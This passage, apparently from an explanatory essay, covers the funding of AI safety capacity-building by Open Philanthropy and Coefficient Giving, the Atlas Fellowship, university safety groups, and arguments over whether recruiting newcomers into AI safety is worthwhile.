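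That sum is for all American philanthropy. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) predicted tens of billions of dollars for effective altruism, but Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, because the individual donors will make their own choices. Both listings were still only planned in September 2026.

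Funding had already grown without them. Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, about three times its 2022 total. Its staff expected about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to go to AI grants that year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Coefficient Giving had also halved its bar for global health grants. If a dollar spent on movement-building also became half as valuable, the threshold in the invented example would fall from $1,333 to about $667 in the old dollars, and paying to save time would again look attractive.

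Skilled grantmakers' time was still scarce. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants and that they would soon direct more than $1 billion a year. At $1 billion, that is $17 million to $33 million each, compared with about $15 million for each of the four people on Zabel's team in 2021. Coefficient Giving had closed an open call so that staff could fill gaps that had drawn no good applications. Filling those gaps takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications, so closing the call makes sense only if the resulting grants do much more good.

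The shortage of time in 2026 therefore resembles that of early 2022, and the supply of money is again growing. The risk to that money is also similar. In 2022 it depended heavily on a cryptocurrency exchange and on one technology company's shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that funding for independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the valuations of the AI companies themselves. If those valuations fall, the value of a dollar to grantmakers will rise again, perhaps as quickly as it did in 2022. Funders therefore have a reason to prefer spending they can end if money runs short. They can close a scholarship programme once the current students finish, whereas Effective Ventures needed more than a year to sell Wytham Abbey and lost most of what it had paid.

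## What the team judged and planned for AI safety

Near the end of the review, Zabel listed areas where the team might spend tens of millions of dollars more if it could hire the right people. The first was bringing people into AI safety research, for example through university AI safety groups and AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that the effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, had started. Zabel thought such projects could easily be as cost-effective as the team's earlier grants, but did not estimate how many researchers they would produce.

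Zabel expected good AI safety research to attract people to the field too, partly because progress by a talented team makes the problem look less hopeless. Zabel also thought many movement-builders underestimated the value of studying the causes they promoted. Someone who doesn't understand AI safety will struggle to interest a good researcher in it, and a clumsy explanation may put that researcher off.

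Zabel admitted to "flinching away" from the most pessimistic views of AI. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, thought that developers would very probably build powerful AI with goals of its own, and that most or all alignment research had little chance of preventing a catastrophe. Much of this made sense to Zabel, but it was frightening and implied that a person in Zabel's position could do little good. Zabel worried that this discomfort might lead to underestimating the danger.

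There is a reasonable argument for planning around the hopeful case anyway, which Zabel accepted with two reservations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pessimists have a 50% chance of being right, and that a project raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 in 10,000 if they are wrong but only 1 in a million if they are right. About 99% of the project's expected benefit then comes from the hopeful case, so the funder can almost ignore the pessimistic one. Zabel's reservations were that a funder who reasons this way may miss difficult ways to help in the pessimistic case, and may do harm there. If the same project lowered the chance of a good outcome by 1 in 10,000 in the pessimistic case, for example by speeding up AI development, its expected benefit would be zero.

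### The other plans and the Atlas Fellowship

The team also planned to work more with high-school students and undergraduates. The rest of Zabel's list covered four kinds of project:

- **Media:** more good books, web writing and videos about effective altruism, longtermism and powerful new technologies.
- **Training in reasoning:** practice in estimating probabilities and noticing one's own biases. Zabel feared a glut of newcomers who adopted the movement's beliefs without being able to criticise them.
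- **Work outside English-speaking countries:** translations and university groups in places where recruiters had not yet reached most of the likely candidates.
- **Advertising:** promotion of existing material, which takes money and marketing skill but less of the deep understanding needed to write something new.

The team acted quickly on some of these plans, and by August 2022 it had paid groups in Brazil and Japan to translate articles and videos. The plan for reasoning fared worse for at least one prominent organisation, Lightcone, which runs the rationality forum LessWrong. According to a comment on *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*, Habryka later said that Lightcone could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures.

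The Atlas Fellowship was the most ambitious high-school project. It brought gifted teenagers to the San Francisco Bay Area for 11 days of classes and discussion, and gave them scholarships. Open Philanthropy granted it $5 million through the Centre for Effective Altruism in March 2022 and added $1.8 million that December. Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023) records another $2 million in April 2023, for a total of $8.8 million. The FTX Future Fund had also given $5 million, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* page.

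The scholarships drew criticism. In a Forum post also called *Atlas Fellowship*, a friend of many of the fellows added up the advertised awards: $50,000 each for 100 students, smaller prizes for others and a $1 million project fund. The total was $6.74 million before any spending on teachers, travel or a venue. By 2023 the scholarship had fallen to $10,000.

The Atlas Fellowship taught 111 fellows from 18 countries in 2022 and planned for up to 100 more in 2023, but closed in November 2023. Its co-founder wrote in the *November 2023 Update* (2023) that funders were unlikely to support growth to hundreds of students a year and that the programme had succeeded "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". The co-founder and other staff also expected to do more good by working directly on making advanced AI safe.

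The lower scholarship suggests that Atlas could have cut its costs further, but the admission about results is harder to explain by the fall in funding. The students were also still very young when Atlas closed, so neither the staff nor the funders could have known much about their careers. One benefit came through Aric Floyd, who taught at Atlas and met a colleague there who later hired Floyd to present AI videos for 80,000 Hours.

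### Recruiting people directly into AI safety

In August 2022, Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, renewed the team's call for outreach projects, including ones that bring people into AI safety research. Rose also invited university AI safety groups, such as the Harvard AI Safety Team, to apply for money to pay their organisers.

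Bergal later collected the stories of three people connected to that group. When Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard, seven to ten people were meeting weekly in a dining hall. He later led the group and went to work on alignment at OpenAI. Adam Kaufman joined its reading group and went on to work at Redwood Research. Max Nadeau became an AI safety grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. Wu and Kaufman both thought the group had made a real difference to them. These hand-picked stories show what a student group can achieve at its best.

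None of this required students to become effective altruists first. Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, argued that recruiters should rely less on effective altruism and longtermism and talk more about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. Zabel wrote the first version in July 2022 as a memo for a retreat.

Zabel and many colleagues had become concerned about AI risk through effective altruism, and had assumed that others would too. Zabel asked them to imagine waking up with no memory of this and learning that AI might soon kill everyone. They would probably tell people about the danger directly rather than start with a philosophy of doing good or an argument about the distant future, since anyone who believes that "you and your loved ones might literally die" already has a reason to act. Ten years earlier the danger had seemed remote,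 so it took an unusual concern for future people to make it a priority. By 2023 rapid progress in AI had made the direct warning much easier to believe.

The main evidence against Zabel's proposal was how people had come to work on existential risk. Zabel conceded that a surprisingly large share of those doing valuable work had come through effective altruism, and that few had come through the direct appeal alone. But recruiters had rarely tried the direct appeal, so the small number it had brought in did not show how well it would work. Zabel wanted a "medium-sized reallocation" for a few years and expected effective altruism to keep attracting good people.

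Commenters raised several objections:

- Ollie Base of the Centre for Effective Altruism pointed out that a movement that had settled on its best pitch in the early 2010s might have promoted effective charities and taken much longer to notice AI risk.
- Jelle Donders thought that people recruited for a single cause would be less willing to move if a better one appeared.
- Nick Laing doubted that fear of extinction would inspire the lasting commitment that a rich philosophy can.
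- David Nash wanted recruiters to be more specific still, because experienced professionals tend to care about AI or biosecurity and not about existential risk in general.

Base and Donders make a good case for keeping some people who compare causes in the movement, but their argument is weaker support for putting every AI researcher through the same education. One commenter had made preventing an AI catastrophe a life's work while rejecting both longtermism and utilitarianism, and was the kind of person Zabel feared the movement was missing.

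A small survey from the same year found support for both sides. Justen, Base and Li, all at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote to 54 AI safety experts and received 19 replies. Most respondents agreed that organisations with an effective altruism brand should usually drop it if they want to contribute to AI safety. Most also thought that contact with effective altruism improves people's safety work, for example by teaching them to set sensible priorities. A majority wanted separate AI safety and effective altruism groups at the top 20 universities, but were unsure about separating them at the top 100. The Centre already knew these experts, which probably made their answers more favourable to effective altruism.

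In 2023 the team renamed itself Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. It had been the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team in Zabel's review, and then Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), staff explained that people don't need a longtermist philosophy to work on risks from AI or biology. They said the new name did not reflect a sharp break in how they worked, though the hiring round they were advertising did include a post specifically for AI safety capacity-building.

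Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, mildly opposed the wider shift that included the renaming. Barnes accepted that the shift might bring in more resources, but feared it would harm the community's reasoning and longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophes.

The team also replaced its 2021 outreach funding call with two new ones. The first, described in Rose and Bergal's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, is entirely about AI. On its website, Open Philanthropy defined capacity-building as improving society's ability to navigate AI risks, which includes public discussion as well as recruitment. The second call still covers effective altruism, along with biosecurity, forecasting and other subjects (CSDE, *Coefficient Giving*, 2026). Open Philanthropy also decided to hand its funding of effective altruism student groups to someone else,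 explaining in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group* that such groups take an unusual amount of effort to fund well.

By March 2026 the team was working mostly on AI and had grown from four people to 11, who made up a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking staff. It gave more than $150 million in 2025, two and a half times its 2021 total. Its largest grantees included MATS, the research training programme formerly called SERI MATS; Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley; BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses; and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

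### Direct work or capacity-building

Bergal thinks too few people want to do capacity-building work. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she argues that many people who now only just get hired by safety organisations, such as Apollo, Redwood, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help start a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good that way.

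The argument starts from the idea that someone who spends a short time persuading an equally talented friend to take up AI safety, then returns to research, nearly doubles their lifetime contribution. This holds only if such persuasion works and the research given up was not worth more. Bergal uses surveys and career stories to address the first condition. For the second, Bergal relies on intuition and admits to having no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

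Bergal also asked people outside the team for their views. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that the field does too little capacity-building, but put more weight on researchers doing some of it alongside their research. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, did not know how many of the new hires could start an organisation, but said those who could "should strongly consider doing so". He also thought MATS's early record had embarrassed anyone who would have advised against working there. These are informed opinions, but Redwood has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and the others Bergal quotes work at Coefficient Giving.

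One commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028. On that view, perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers, so funders should already be spending less on beginners. Coefficient Giving shares some of this premise. It wrote in its spring 2026 hiring notice that there were plausibly only a few years left to prepare.

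One reply was that newcomers, including some university students, often do useful work less than a year after getting involved. Another was that most of the good they do comes from helping the public and governments understand AI, not from research. The critic agreed that the objection applies much less to policy and communications, but warned that newcomers who cannot contribute to research will find it harder to attract mentors, and that AI may soon be able to manage other AI systems without these newcomers.

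The value of recruiting people into AI safety depends heavily on how long they take to become useful. Suppose human work can affect the outcome for only three more years, and an organiser gives up one year of research to recruit two equally able people who would not otherwise have joined the field. If each needs a year of training, they contribute four years of work in total, but if each needs two and a half years, they contribute only one, which just replaces the year the organiser gave up.

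The career stories include some very quick starts. Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material for a Redwood training camp before teaching on it, and then became an intern there. But Nadeau had worried about human-level AI since high school and had learned practical machine learning at university. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo after a few months at MATS, but eight years after first reading about the subject. Rose's earlier estimate, that people often took two to four years to get from first contact to serious involvement, fits these longer histories better. The reply is therefore more convincing for programmes that help people who are already prepared than for those that introduce the subject to teenagers. Its defender conceded that short timelines weaken the case for high-school outreach, though another commenter knew of high-school students who had become useful within a year.

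Shorter timelines also led Coefficient Giving to close an open call and put more staff time into seeking out founders, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

People who learn about AI safety may do harm by taking jobs making AI more powerful. One critic argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to interest people in existential risk. If those companies count as results of capacity-building, the critic thought, it has probably done far more harm than good.

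A defender cited figures for MATS alumni: about 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. Someone from MATS gave a less favourable ratio from its longer-term career data, with eight people in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. The same person guessed that a typical new safety researcher offsets 10 to 100 new capabilities researchers, in which case even a much worse ratio would be acceptable.

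The defender also gave an invented example in which a programme adds 500 people each to groups of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, lowering the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The programme would improve the ratio but also speed up AI development, and a MIRI-style pessimist who thinks most alignment research has little hope of working would not think the extra 500 safety researchers made up for that. Another commenter objected that some research classed as safety helps companies build more capable systems without solving the harder problem of controlling AI much smarter than people.

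Bergal's defenders replied that anyone who blames capacity-building for the AI companies must also credit it with the wider movement to prevent AI catastrophes. They argued that without that movement, the world would have faced the same dangers a little later and much less prepared. They also thought that so much money now flows into AI that a few extra recruits can hardly accelerate it. That last point is a good defence of today's programmes, but does little to settle whether the early ones did harm. One critic of the early record suggested judging programmes separately, by whether they send people to places that reward building more powerful AI or places that reward helping others understand it.

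A third critic had met dozens of people who felt pressure to move into AI regardless of their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should do so. Defenders answered that the field also needs managers, recruiters, and policy and operations staff. One knew two doctors with a background in public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk. The 19 experts surveyed in 2023 most wanted more information security specialists, whose experience carries over directly.

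The success of two doctors is little evidence of how often such moves work out, and there may not be enough jobs for everyone who tries. A commenter on the grantmaker shortage complained that organisations plead for applicants and then reject thousands of very able ones. A Coefficient Giving manager replied that the organisation often hires generalists straight from university, but can hire only a limited number before it needs more experienced managers. Another commenter noted that the recent graduates the manager named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

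One commenter proposed a kind of insurance for people who already work in the field and are afraid to leave a secure job. Coefficient Giving would promise to pay $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to anyone it had encouraged to start a capacity-building project, if the project failed and they could not find another decent job. The commenter expected payouts to be rare, because most people that capable would soon find work.
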